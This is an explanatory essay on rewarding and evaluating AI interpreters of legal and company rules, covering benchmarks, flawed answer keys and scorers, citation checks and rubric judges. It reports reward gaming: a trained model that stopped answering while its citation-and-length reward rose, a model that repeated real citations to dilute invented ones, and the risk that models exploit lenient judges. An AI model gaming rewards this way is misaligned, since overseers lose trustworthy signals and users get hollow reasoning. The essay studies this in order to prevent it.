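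The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner suggested that the models are formalist because they learn from judicial opinions, which contain the "official story" of a decision and not necessarily what motivated it. If he is right, rewarding an interpreter for matching the written reasoning teaches it the official story, while rewarding it for matching outcomes also teaches it whatever else influenced the judges. If the privacy board tends to be lenient with departments that are short of staff, outcome labels will teach the interpreter to be lenient with them too. A developer who wants to predict the board's rulings would consider that accurate, but a textualist would consider it a mistake.

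### Rulings made for AI systems and platforms

Developers can also commission rulings. *Case Repositories* (2023) describes a process in which domain experts, members of the public and language models assemble a collection of precedents to guide an AI system and supplement a written constitution. Caputo explains that its proponents think people can often agree on particular cases even when they cannot agree on a principle or its meaning. Caputo, who has since begun working with them, traces the idea to the common law and to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's defence of reasoning by analogy.

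A repository can include cases that would never reach a board through a dispute, such as the broker sale and the parcel carrier, because its organisers choose the cases. But its decisions have authority only if the developer adopts them, and until then they are much like expert labels.

An interpreter can also consult rulings at run time without training on them. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes a procedure for when a constitution is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The procedure finds past cases that may be relevant, selects precedents from them and uses those to reach a judgment. In one version people make the decisions with an interactive tool, and in another a language model does so through a series of prompts. If the board overrules the catalogue decision, the company only has to delete it from the collection. However, Katz and Zamir's results suggest that a model may receive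 a precedent and not use it. A developer can check whether precedents affect the verdict by giving the interpreter C twice, once with the catalogue ruling and once with a ruling that contractors are third parties, and comparing the results.

The best-known private body of this kind is the Oversight Board, which Facebook (now Meta) set up to review its content decisions. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises the board's decision on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. The board upheld the ban but objected to its indefinite length, because Facebook's policies included no such penalty. It gave Facebook six months to set a time limit or make the ban permanent. A dataset of outcomes would record this case as "upheld" and omit the finding that Facebook had gone beyond its own policies. The dataset's builder must also decide whether to use the board's ruling or the platform's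 response as the label, since the two can differ. Facebook had followed only four of five earlier decisions.

### Whether a body can misread its own rule

One could argue that an authorised body's rulings cannot be wrong about its own rules. The company wrote the customer-data rule and gave its privacy board the final say on it, so nobody else can decide what "third party" means in it. On this view, every ruling is a correct label, and an interpreter that disagrees with one is mistaken by definition.

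But suppose the board approves the table of statistics in D because nobody noticed the row for the village with one customer. If the board's rulings defined correctness, the approval would be correct, and the board could never say later that it had made a mistake. Similarly, in the Trump case, if Facebook's decisions had defined what its own policies meant, the Oversight Board would have had nothing to object to.

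Hart answered by comparing a court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's decision is final, so a goal he wrongly disallows does not count. But he is trying to apply a scoring rule that the players also know, and they can correctly say he got it wrong. If a goal were whatever the scorer called a goal, he would have no rule to apply, and the players would be playing a different game.

If Hart is right, how far a developer should trust a ruling depends on whether the rule is clear. Where the rule leaves a question open, as in C, the board's choice settles it, and the interpreter should learn that choice as the correct reading. (Dworkin would say the board could be wrong even there.) Where the rule is clear, a ruling is strong evidence of the correct reading, but the developer should have experts check a random sample of rulings and send apparent mistakes back to the board before training on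 them. The sample should not consist of rulings the interpreter disagrees with, because the interpreter would then be choosing which of its own training labels to challenge.

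## Legal benchmarks and computed answers as rewards

A company whose privacy board has decided only a few cases can still download thousands of legal questions with answers. A legal-reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with an answer key and a scoring procedure. Researchers build benchmarks to compare models, but a developer can also use the answer key to compute rewards. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) describes the usual method. A program extracts the text between two answer tags in the model's output and compares it with the reference answer. It gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

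This reward takes little compute. When the answer is a number or a plain yes or no, grading also doesn't require a judge model, which a fluent explanation could bias. How well the reward tracks fidelity depends on what the questions test and whether the answer key is correct.

### What the benchmarks ask

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) collects 162 tasks, many of them written by legal professionals, from 36 sources. They cover six types of reasoning: spotting a legal issue, recalling a rule, applying it, reaching a conclusion under it, interpreting a text and understanding a legal argument. Nearly 120 tasks count as interpretation, but most of these involve identifying what a document contains, such as whether a contract clause lets one party audit the other's records. Only three tasks use statutory text. In one task closer to a rule interpreter's work, the model is told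 which body of law governs goods and which governs services, and must decide which applies when Alice sells Bob her bike.

*LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) covers Chinese law with 20 tasks, of which two involve memorising law, ten understanding legal text and eight applying the law. The last group includes predicting the charge and the prison term from the facts of a criminal case. The answer keys for those predictions are what courts decided, so they have the strengths and weaknesses of past rulings.

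SARA, a set of tax questions, is the closest of the three to pure rule-following. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, simplified nine sections of the US tax code and wrote 276 yes/no cases and 100 cases that ask how much tax someone owes. They also translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a logic programming language, and the program answers every question correctly.

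A question in the style of SARA might go like this. Alice's husband died in 2015. She has no children, lives alone and has not remarried. Her taxable income in 2017 was $42,100. How much tax does she owe for that year?

1. The statute has different tax tables for different people. In everyday English Alice is a surviving spouse, but the tax code reserves that status for people who keep a home for a dependent child. She therefore falls under the table for unmarried people.
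2. For incomes between $22,100 and $53,500, that table charges "$3,315, plus 28% of the excess over $22,100".
3. The excess is $20,000, and 28 per cent of it is $5,600. Alice owes $8,915.

A model that relied on the everyday meaning would use the wrong table. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses SARA's material, encodes a version of that table in which the 28 per cent band starts at $36,900, which would give an answer of $6,991.

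### Current scores

Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard updated on 13 October, ranks Claude Fable 5 first at 88.56 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51) and Gemini 4 Argon (88.30). Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, scores 87.03, so the newer models have added only about 1.5 points. The remaining questions may be hard, or some of their answer keys may be wrong, and readers can't tell which from the ranking.

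The available SARA scores are older. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), GPT-5 calculated the tax correctly to the nearest dollar in 76 of the 100 cases. On the yes/no cases, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.79 per cent, the best of the earlier results collected in *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026). Kordjamshidi and colleagues found that newer models do better on both tasks, and today's best probably score higher still.

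GPT-4 led the original LawBench ranking of 51 models in 2023. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports recent results on selected tasks. Its small 8-billion-parameter model came second among the models compared on one task, scoring 0.848, and first on another, scoring 0.666. On a separate benchmark of Chinese cases, supervised training on worked examples raised the model's average from 0.641 to 0.767. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and some auxiliary rewards, then added only 0.012.

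### Questions the text settles and questions it doesn't

The answer to Alice's question follows from the text, because the statute defines "surviving spouse" and the remaining steps are arithmetic. The subcontractor upload (C) needs judgment because the customer-data rule doesn't define "third party".

Most benchmark questions resemble Alice's by design. Guha and colleagues limited LegalBench to questions with objectively correct answers and say the benchmark does not help evaluate tasks where "reasonable minds may differ". According to Jurayj and colleagues, SARA's builders edited the statutes to make them unambiguous. Answer keys are less certain when questions require judgment. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests, for instance, whether models can distinguish a court that criticised an earlier case from one that merely questioned it. The paper acknowledges that some answers it marks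 as incorrect may be "not wrong" in law.

A high score on Alice's kind of question is weak evidence about C because the builders have removed the step that makes C difficult. A model can follow every definition it is given and still have no sound way to proceed without one. Low scores are more informative, since an interpreter that overlooks a stated exception in a tax statute will probably overlook one in a company's rule too. In *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), leading models reproduced the facts and outcomes of negligence cases better than the court's application of law to those facts. That fits a gap between the two skills, although only one law student annotated each judgment. *BenGER* (2026) goes beyond an answer key: models write full solutions to German cases, and a judge model grades them against a rubric. The best models score in the upper 60s out of 100, but the scale is too different from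 LegalBench's for a direct comparison.

Training on such keys also discourages the interpreter from answering "unsure", a verdict it needs. LegalBench leaves out unsettled questions, so "unsure" gets no reward and GRPO makes it rarer. A few benchmarks accept a request for clarification, which would suit the aggregate statistics (D) but not C.

### Law written as a program

Once someone has written a statute as a program, the program can compute the answer key for any number of new cases. *Closing the Loop* proposes a training method that would extend this approach to law in general.

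1. A language model translates a legal provision into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for statutes. Catala represents a rule as a default with exceptions. If two exceptions apply at once the program returns a conflict, and if nothing applies it returns a gap.
2. A small checking program, called the kernel, examines the translation. It looks for category mistakes and for inputs that produce no result. It also uses a solver to search for any input that would break a stated constraint, such as that tax is never negative.
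3. The translation earns full reward if it is well formed and passes a suite of tests, partial reward if it is well formed but fails the checks on its constraints, and nothing if it is malformed.
4. GRPO trains the model on these rewards, and legal experts correct the provisions on which its results are mixed or uncertain.

One of its examples is the German law on deadlines, where a program can compute the answer. February has no 31st, so a period of one month from 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day is a weekend or public holiday.

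*Closing the Loop* presents a design and describes itself as a theoretical foundation. It reports no trained model or benchmark results. As evidence that the translation step is feasible, it cites work in which GPT-4.1 produced valid Catala syntax 88.8 per cent of the time on French tax law, though code with valid syntax can still state the wrong rule.

The main objection is that whoever encodes a rule has already interpreted it. A program for the customer-data rule must state whether a firm under contract is a third party. The kernel will confirm that C is a violation if the translator writes that it is, and that C is permitted if the translator writes that it isn't.

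*Closing the Loop* accepts the objection and suggests ways to narrow the gap. Developers can test the program against worked examples from legal commentary, generate many inputs to reach its unusual branches, and set the code beside the statute so that lawyers can review each paragraph. The paper adds that other AI systems also have to interpret the rule, and that they make calculation errors and invent sources too.

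This is a good reply for German deadlines, where commentaries contain many worked examples. But those examples are also expert labels, and a company's one-sentence rule has no commentary. Generated inputs can expose a conflict or a gap in the code, but someone still has to supply the correct answers. For questions of judgment, the kernel checks only that the argument addresses every required issue in a valid order, so an interpreter could get a full score for either verdict on C. The proposal works better once an authority has decided the point. If the privacy board rules that subcontractors are not third parties, the company can encode that ruling, and the program will apply it to the next upload.

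*Closing the Loop* also calls its reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because the kernel never rewards what it cannot certify. However, a program can pass its checks and still be wrong. When Jurayj and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 translate SARA's statutes and cases into Prolog, 90 of the 100 programs ran and 75 gave the right tax. A reward for running would also have gone to the 15 programs that ran but gave the wrong tax. The kernel's checks would be stricter, but test suites miss errors too. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined a reference program from DeonticBench for a taxpayer who supports her father. The program counts the father's $2,000 exemption twice and omits the taxpayer's own, but the $4,000 total is still correct, so it passes.

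### Wrong keys and faulty scorers

Xiao and Cai audited nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules. In RuleArena Tax, the instructions for one line of a tax form say to enter zero if the result is zero or less, but the program that computed the answer key omitted this step. In one case, the key lists a refund of $387 although the taxpayer owes $703. Correcting the omission changes 27 of the 300 answers.

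They also found that LegalBench's scorer for SARA's tax amounts deletes decimal points before reading the number and accepts any answer within about 10 per cent of the key. The table shows Alice's case scored this way and by exact match to the nearest dollar.

| Answer | How the model arrived at it | Exact match | LegalBench's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,915 | Correct reading | 1 | 1 |
| $8,915.00 | Correct reading | 1 | 0 (read as 891,500) |
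| $9,515 | Took the rate to be 31 per cent | 0 | 1 |
| $6,991 | Used the table for surviving spouses | 0 | 0 |

On the 96 test cases of this type, fixing how the scorer handled the decimal point raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, although their answers had not changed. Using the original scorer as a reward would mainly teach a model to leave out the cents.

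Wrong answer keys do more harm as the model improves. If an interpreter trained on RuleArena Tax learns to answer the 273 correctly keyed cases reliably, those cases stop contributing to training, and the remaining training mostly rewards ignoring an instruction. For example, when three of four answers to a wrongly keyed case follow the form and one forgets to enter zero, the three receive a reward of 0 and the fourth receives 1, with an advantage of +1.73.

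Some answer keys contain contradictory labels. PolicyGuardBench tests whether an agent's actions broke a policy, and its stricter test set contains 60 groups of identical inputs with opposite labels. An interpreter that always gives identical inputs the same answer must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels. This is a small share, and Xiao and Cai selected many of their other examples, so their audit does not show how common errors are in legal benchmarks generally.

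### Guessing

LegalBench has 162 tasks, and 112 of them have only two possible answers. Holzenberger and colleagues wrote SARA's yes/no cases in pairs, one where a section of the statute applies and one where it doesn't, so an interpreter that always answers yes gets half of them right. *Better Call Reward* (2026) also used a balanced set of yes/no tasks, taken from LegalBench, to study rewards that models can game. Balance limits the score an interpreter can get by always giving the same answer, but it doesn't stop lucky guesses. An interpreter that can work out 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80 per cent, and GRPO will reinforce whatever reasoning came before each lucky guess.

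Tax amounts are much harder to guess. Jurayj and colleagues report that always answering $0 gets 5 of the 100 cases right. A correct amount is better evidence that the model followed the statute, although errors can still cancel out, as they did in the DeonticBench program. Rewarding the reasoning as well may help. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), this produced more accurate final answers than rewarding the answers alone.

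*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) warns that when researchers take labels from court registries, the case text sometimes reveals the answer. It recommends publishing the score from always giving the same answer and the scores models get when parts of the input are hidden.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. SARA has been public since 2020 and LegalBench since 2023, so any recent model may have been trained on both. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for contamination with a quiz that placed an original SARA case among three reworded versions. A model that was not trained on SARA should pick the original no more often than chance. Because models tend to favour certain positions in a list, the researchers first ran the quiz without any originals, then put the originals in the positions each model avoided. They conclude that contamination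 can inflate scores.

They also built new versions of SARA by changing amounts in the statutes, the facts or both, and recomputing the answers in Prolog. Models that answered directly were less stable under these changes than systems that translated the facts into Prolog and left the reasoning to a program. If the rate in Alice's table became 31 per cent, she would owe $9,515, and a model that still answered $8,915 would be applying a memorized rule instead of the one in its prompt. LegalBench's scorer would accept that answer, since the two amounts are within 10 per cent of each other.

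Old questions don't always inflate scores. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), an untuned model averaged 83.4 out of 175 points on the Japanese bar exams from 2019 to 2023, which had been public for years, and scored 88 on the new 2026 exam. When the model could also look up legal sources, it scored between 104 and 131 on the older exams and 104 on the new one, so some inflation is still possible. The exams also vary in difficulty, so this comparison could miss a modest effect.

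### A benchmark after training

If a developer trains an interpreter on a benchmark's test questions, a high score may only show that it has memorized the answers. Holding some questions back from training prevents this, but those questions come from the same builders and go through the same scorer, so an interpreter that has learned to leave the cents out of its answers will do well on them too.

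Computed answers make it easier to replace a test that has already been used. A developer can train on one set of altered tax cases and generate another for testing, with new amounts and newly computed answers. But if only the amounts change, the interpreter may learn only how those nine sections fit together and do badly on a tenth. The test should therefore include rules absent from training, preferably written by other people and scored by a different program. For the customer-data rule, it also needs cases like the parcel carrier (B), where someone must decide what counts as consent before a program can compute the answer.

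## Rewards for citations, style and reasoning

Under a yes/no answer key, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful reading, so many developers also reward the reasoning that comes before the verdict. An interpreter that forbids the broker sale (A) because "selling is always forbidden" would earn less than one that considered who the broker was and whether the customers had agreed. Even in the subcontractor upload (C), which has no agreed verdict, a grader can check whether the interpreter recognized that the rule doesn't define "third party".

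Developers score reasoning in three ways. A program can count surface features, such as citations and legal terms. It can look up each citation in a database to see whether the cited law exists. A judge model can also score the reasoning against a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each.

*Unilaw-R1* combines an answer key with a judge model's score:

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

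Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1. The judge model scores legal validity 0, 1 or 2, depending on how well the reasoning fits the reference answer and follows legal form, which moves from a rule through the facts to a conclusion. A correct answer with worthless reasoning scores 1.0, while a wrong answer scores at most 0.3, so the weights seem to make accuracy count most.

GRPO undoes much of this weighting, just as it magnified the small completion bonus. Suppose all four responses to A say "violation" in the right format, and the judge model scores three of them 2 for legal validity and the fourth 0. The rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0. The advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth, the same as if only the fourth had given the wrong verdict. Once an interpreter reliably gets a case's verdict and the format right, further training on that case depends only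 on the judge model's scores for its reasoning.

Developers can also teach reasoning by example before any reinforcement learning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, describe a family of Chinese legal models trained this way. They observe that the logic in legal documents is often implicit or fragmented, so they had another model write out the steps and trained on the results. They then used reinforcement learning, which progressed from memorising law to understanding it and reasoning with it. The written-out steps give a model a pattern to follow, but they are reconstructed and may differ from the steps that led the court to its decision.

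### Counting citations and legal terms

*Better Call Reward* tests a reward made entirely of surface counts. Its researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 16 sets of yes/no questions from LegalBench. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not depend on that line:

r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

The formula uses a standardised score for each feature. The program subtracts the untrained model's average, divides by its standard deviation and caps the result at 3 in either direction. The untrained model averaged 108 words with a standard deviation of about 67, so a response of 175 words earned 0.3 for its length. The length reward stopped growing at about 308 words.

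The table shows the results on 320 test questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

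The researchers counted a missing answer as wrong. Missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, since 65.7 per cent of 10.9 per cent is 7.2 per cent. In one example, the untrained model correctly answered a question about a contract with "Answer: Yes", while the trained model wrote 203 words about the clause without answering.

It is unclear whether the model could still read the law as well as before training. The figure of 65.7 per cent comes from only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the trained model answered five and got one right. The untrained model's accuracy was also close to chance, so training could not have lowered it much.

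### Why the answers disappeared

*Better Call Reward* proves that never answering is an optimal policy under this reward if the model can write equally long, citation-filled text whether or not it commits to an answer.

1. The reward ignores the answer line, so leaving it out costs nothing.
2. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, because it is short and cites nothing.
3. A policy of never answering therefore earns at least as much as any policy whose responses have the same average features. It earns more than any policy that sometimes gives short answers.

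The proof shows that the model had no incentive to answer, but not that it had an incentive to avoid answering. A long essay full of citations would have earned the same reward whether it ended with "Answer: Yes" or stopped before giving an answer.

The missing reason may be a technical limit. The software capped each response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the length reward kept growing up to 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses grew from 136 tokens early in training to an average of 250 in the second half, and the prompt required the answer to come last. The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have run out of room. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers left that for future work. Either way, the model gamed the reward, which kept rising while the responses became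 nearly useless.

The paper suggests two simple repairs, asking for the answer first and stopping the reward for extra length well below the cut-off. It also suggests adding a correctness term worth +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Any positive weight on this term means that adding a correct answer to an essay increases its reward. But the weight must exceed about 2 before a bare correct answer can compete with the essays, whose reward averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training.

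The correctness term still gives a guessing model no reason to answer, because guesses on balanced yes/no questions earn zero on average. The paper also suggests penalizing missing answers. An interpreter should be penalized for giving no answer, but not for answering "unsure", which may be the right verdict on C.

The researchers built several warning measures and reported how they failed. The Confidence Theater Score was meant to measure how lawyerly a response looked, regardless of its correctness, but it depended almost entirely on length, so it rose to its maximum along with the reward. The Citation Plausibility Rate checked only the form of citations. A case name passed if it had two parties with at least three letters each, so all 12 case names that the program found in the trained model's responses to the smaller test set passed, including five mentions of "Boxx v. Long". Some of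 the 12 may be real cases whose names the program shortened.

A third measure, the Regret Gap, compares gains in the reward with gains in correct answers. It did detect the divergence, but it needs an answer key, so it cannot monitor training on cases like C.

This was one training run on one model with one set of weights. Developers would rarely train an interpreter on surface counts alone, and in practice would add such a reward to one for correct answers.

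### Checking that cited laws exist

Hu and colleagues ran an experiment with that combination. Their model, also built on Qwen3-8B, earned rewards for correct answers throughout, and they added one auxiliary reward for authentic citations:

authenticity reward = authentic citations ÷ all citations

A response with no citations earned 0. For each statute cited in the reasoning, a program found the most similar provision in a database. It accepted the citation only if the name and number matched and the quoted words appeared in the official text. An equivalent check for cases would reject "Boxx v. Long".

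The table compares the model before reinforcement learning with two trained versions, one in which the authenticity reward stayed on throughout and one in which the software could switch it off.

| | Before | Reward always on | Reward switched off when unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
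| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

When the reward was always on, the model learned to repeat itself. Suppose a response cites two real provisions and two invented ones, for a reward of 0.5. If it cites one of the real provisions eight more times, 10 of its 12 citations are authentic and the reward rises to 0.83, even though both invented citations remain.

The averages suggest that most of the increase came from this kind of dilution. Before reinforcement learning, a response had about 3.18 × (1 − 0.542) ≈ 1.46 false citations. If that number had stayed the same while total citations rose to 12.46, the reward would have reached 1 − 1.46/12.46 ≈ 0.88. The actual reward of 0.934 implies about 0.82 false citations per response. So the model did invent somewhat less law, but repetition alone could have produced 0.34 of the 0.39 increase. (These figures are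 rough, because an average of ratios is not the same as a ratio of averages.)

Counting each provision only once would stop the repetition, but a model could still add real provisions that are irrelevant to the case, since the program checks only that they exist. The check would be almost worthless for the customer-data rule, which is one sentence long, because an interpreter could quote it perfectly every time and still misread "third party".

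### Retiring a reward and rolling back

The version in the last column used a procedure that Hu and colleagues call LABPO, which treats auxiliary rewards as temporary.

1. The software adds one auxiliary reward to the rewards for correct answers.
2. After every 100 training steps, it tests the model on a separate development set and records the best score so far.
3. If the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over four tests, the software retires the auxiliary reward. It also restores the model to the saved version with the best score.
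4. It then turns on the next auxiliary reward. After the last one, training continues with the rewards for correct answers alone.

Retiring the reward removes the incentive to repeat citations, and the rollback discards much of what the model learned after the reward stopped helping. This limited the gaming but didn't end it, as the LABPO model still used a third more citations than before reinforcement learning. By the same rough calculation, it made about 1.02 false citations per response, slightly more than the model that gamed the reward. But the citations are meant to help the model apply statutes, and it did better at that.

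The benefit was modest in the full training runs, which used six auxiliary rewards in turn. LABPO scored 0.7786 on a benchmark of Chinese cases, compared with 0.7684 for training on correct answers alone. Training on all the rewards together scored 0.7671, so the auxiliary rewards did not help when they were used throughout. In a separate experiment, changing the order of the six rewards moved the score by up to 0.0064, so LABPO's gain of 0.0102 is not much larger than the effect of an arbitrary choice of order. LABPO can also require up to 80 per cent more training steps.

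LABPO depends on a development set with reliable answers. For the customer-data rule, that set would contain clear cases such as the broker sale and the parcel carrier (B). If an auxiliary reward kept improving verdicts on those cases but trained the interpreter to handle cases like C badly, the reward would stay on.

### Rubrics drawn from court judgments

Unlike word counts and citation checks, a rubric can test whether the reasoning deals with the right questions. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* introduced LEGIT, a dataset of about 24,000 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion. In one case, the claim at the top is that an insurer must pay for a death. Below it is the issue of whether the death was an insured accident, which depends on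 whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external.

A judge model gives a response up to 10 points. Five are for predicting the court's final order. Two are for covering the issues below the top level and three are for reaching the court's conclusions on them, divided equally among the issues.

A tree for C might have three such issues: whether the records are customer data, whether the subcontractor is a third party, and whether the customers consented. Suppose the privacy board has found a violation. An answer of "violation" with no reasons gets 5 points, while an answer that discusses all three issues, gets two right and reaches the wrong verdict gets 4.

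The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with GRPO. It scored 4.02 before training, 4.31 after training on the final order alone and 4.77 after training on the whole rubric, close to the 4.82 of a version with almost seven times as many parameters. The comparison between the two trained models favours the rubric, because half of the points are for things that the order-only model was not rewarded for. The rubric-trained model was also more accurate on final orders, which is stronger evidence for the rubric. This may be because the rubric still separates better responses from worse ones when every sampled response gets the order wrong.

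The evaluation was partly independent of the training. Gemma-3-27B was the judge during training and Gemini-2.0-Flash was the judge in the test, so the gain is not limited to one judge. But both judges applied the same rubric, and the researchers trained each version only once.

Training on the rubric also made the model cover fewer issues. A response never loses points directly for raising an issue, but the researchers found that a wrong conclusion on a smaller issue damages the conclusion above it more than leaving the smaller issue out. They think the model therefore learned to avoid subtle issues. An interpreter with this habit could skip the meaning of "third party" in C, the question the privacy board most needs to see.

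### Rubrics for style, content and reasoning

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, divided the quality of Chinese legal writing into three dimensions and built a separate reward for each.

The *Style* reward compares a response's vocabulary, subjective words, conjunctions, sentence length and common phrases with those of 1,000 real judgments. Responses lose reward for sentences longer or shorter than the judges', so padding doesn't raise the reward as it did in *Better Call Reward*. A response that misreads the rule would still score well if its style matched the judges'.

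*Element* has a judge model check whether the response identifies the right parties, facts, statutes and decision. *Chain* checks whether the reasoning steps are in order, complete, correct and free of needless repetition. A program scores these steps when the task prescribes them; otherwise a judge model does.

Rubrics often give several responses the same score. Cai and colleagues therefore trained reward models on pairs of responses that the rubrics had scored differently, which let the reward models make finer distinctions. They then used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B separately for each dimension. They compared this with training on simpler rewards, which were based on correct final answers for Element and Chain and on overlap with a reference text for Style.

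| Dimension | Before reinforcement learning | Simpler reward | Rubric-based reward | Basis of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (out of 10) | 7.32 | 8.43 | 8.54 | Text statistics and a judge model |
| Element (out of 100) | 60.62 | 60.86 | 66.66 | Answer keys |
| Chain (out of 100) | 55.99 | 55.29 | 56.40 | A different judge model |

The Element result is good evidence for rubrics. The rubric-based reward added six points, while the reward for correct answers added almost nothing. The test used 3,000 questions, such as which statute or criminal charge applies, and scored them against answer keys, so a model could not raise its score by pleasing a grader.

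The other two results are weaker. The Chain gain is less than half a point, though the scoring used a separate benchmark's criteria and a judge model that had no part in training. Half of the Style score compares text statistics with those of real judgments, which is very close to what the Style reward measured. Cai and colleagues report each trained model's results only on its own dimension, so their results don't show whether the model trained for Style became less accurate.

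More general methods can also compete with the legal rubrics. When several reward models each picked the best of five responses to the Element questions, the responses chosen by a general-purpose model averaged 68.04, compared with 66.32 for those chosen by the model trained on the Element rubric.

### What judge models let through

A rubric-based reward is only as strict as the judge model that applies it. Two groups of Korean lawyers agreed closely when they applied the LEGIT rubrics to the same responses, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Agreement with the lawyers was lower for the leading commercial models, at 0.62 to 0.74, and only 0.20 for the smallest Gemma model. Model judges agreed with one another more when they assessed separate issues than when they gave each response a single mark out of ten.

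The judges' errors were mostly lenient. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* reports that Gemini-2.0-Flash often gave credit where the lawyers gave none, because it accepted legal concepts that only resembled the right one. Random errors partly cancel out over many cases, but a model trained with GRPO can learn to exploit consistent leniency. In C, an interpreter might write that "the recipient's status requires consideration" and get credit for the third-party issue without having examined it. The lawyers graded responses from off-the-shelf models, so their results don't show how much more undeserved credit a judge would give a model trained against it.

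Zhou's mathematics experiment and the severe gaming in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* suggest that the increase can be large. A rubric narrows what a judge has to decide, but the judge must still recognise whether a passage meets each criterion.

The best protection is to have people check the trained model's output. Hu and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro-Preview compare their model's reasoning with that of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Gemini rated their model's reasoning more helpful in 70 per cent of cases, up from 18 per cent for the untrained Qwen3-8B. That is weak evidence by itself, because the same Gemini model supplied two of the six auxiliary rewards. But three annotators with legal training also compared 500 pairs of responses, each including one from the trained model, without knowing which model wrote which. Gemini's choices matched the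 annotators' combined verdict 84 per cent of the time. Neither the LEGIT experiment nor LexReward reports a similar human check of its trained models.

Someone also has to write the rubric. A court's judgment supplies the issues and conclusions, but a company with a one-sentence rule has few judgments to draw on. Before the privacy board rules on C, a rubric can reward an interpreter for setting out both readings of "third party" and explaining which facts matter under each. If every training case had such a rubric, the interpreter would learn to find two readings even in clear cases like the broker sale. The training set therefore also needs clear cases, with rubrics that deduct points for inventing doubt.

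## Giving the same verdict when the wording changes

A developer with no rubric, label or ruling for the subcontractor upload (C) can still describe it in other words and see whether the interpreter's verdict changes. This works because the test compares the interpreter's verdicts only with one another. An interpreter has paraphrase invariance if it gives the same verdict for all descriptions with the same meaning.

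Let V(r, f, q) be the verdict on a rule worded r and facts worded f, when the prompt puts the question in format q. The interpreter is invariant to

- rewording the rule, if V(r′, f, q) = V(r, f, q) whenever r′ requires the same things as r;
- rewording the facts, if V(r, f′, q) = V(r, f, q) whenever f′ describes the same events;
- changing the question's format, if V(r, f, q′) = V(r, f, q) whenever q′ asks for the same information.

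V is the verdict, not the literal answer. Answering "no" to "Is the upload allowed?" gives the same verdict as answering "yes" to "Does the upload break the rule?"

### Flip rate and variance

The flip rate is the share of rewordings that get a different verdict from the original. If the interpreter also reports a probability, the developer can calculate its variance across the wordings, or the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Suppose an interpreter that must answer yes or no reports these probabilities of a violation:

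| Version | Broker sale (A) | Subcontractor upload (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Rule reworded: "unless the customer consents" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Facts in a different order | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Facts in more formal language | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| "Is this allowed?" | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| "No or yes?" in place of "yes or no?" | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Flip rate | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

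The probabilities for A vary twice as much as those for C, but the software blocks the sale every time. The probabilities for C are close to 0.5, so small changes in them determine whether the records leave the company.

Some verdicts flip even when the wording stays the same. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judge models' ratings agreed poorly over repeated runs of the same prompt. A developer should therefore also rerun the original wording several times. If the verdict on C changes in 10 per cent of identical reruns, a flip rate of 12 per cent across rewordings is mostly noise. Turning off random sampling makes the ratings repeatable, but *Rating Roulette* reports that it also made them agree less with human ratings.

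A low flip rate can also arise by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, criticise developers for validating judge models by exact agreement, which does not correct for chance. The same criticism applies to flip rates, because an interpreter that ignores the case and picks "no violation" at random 95 per cent of the time will disagree with itself on only 9.5 per cent of pairs.

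### Insurance claims and 2,000 paraphrases

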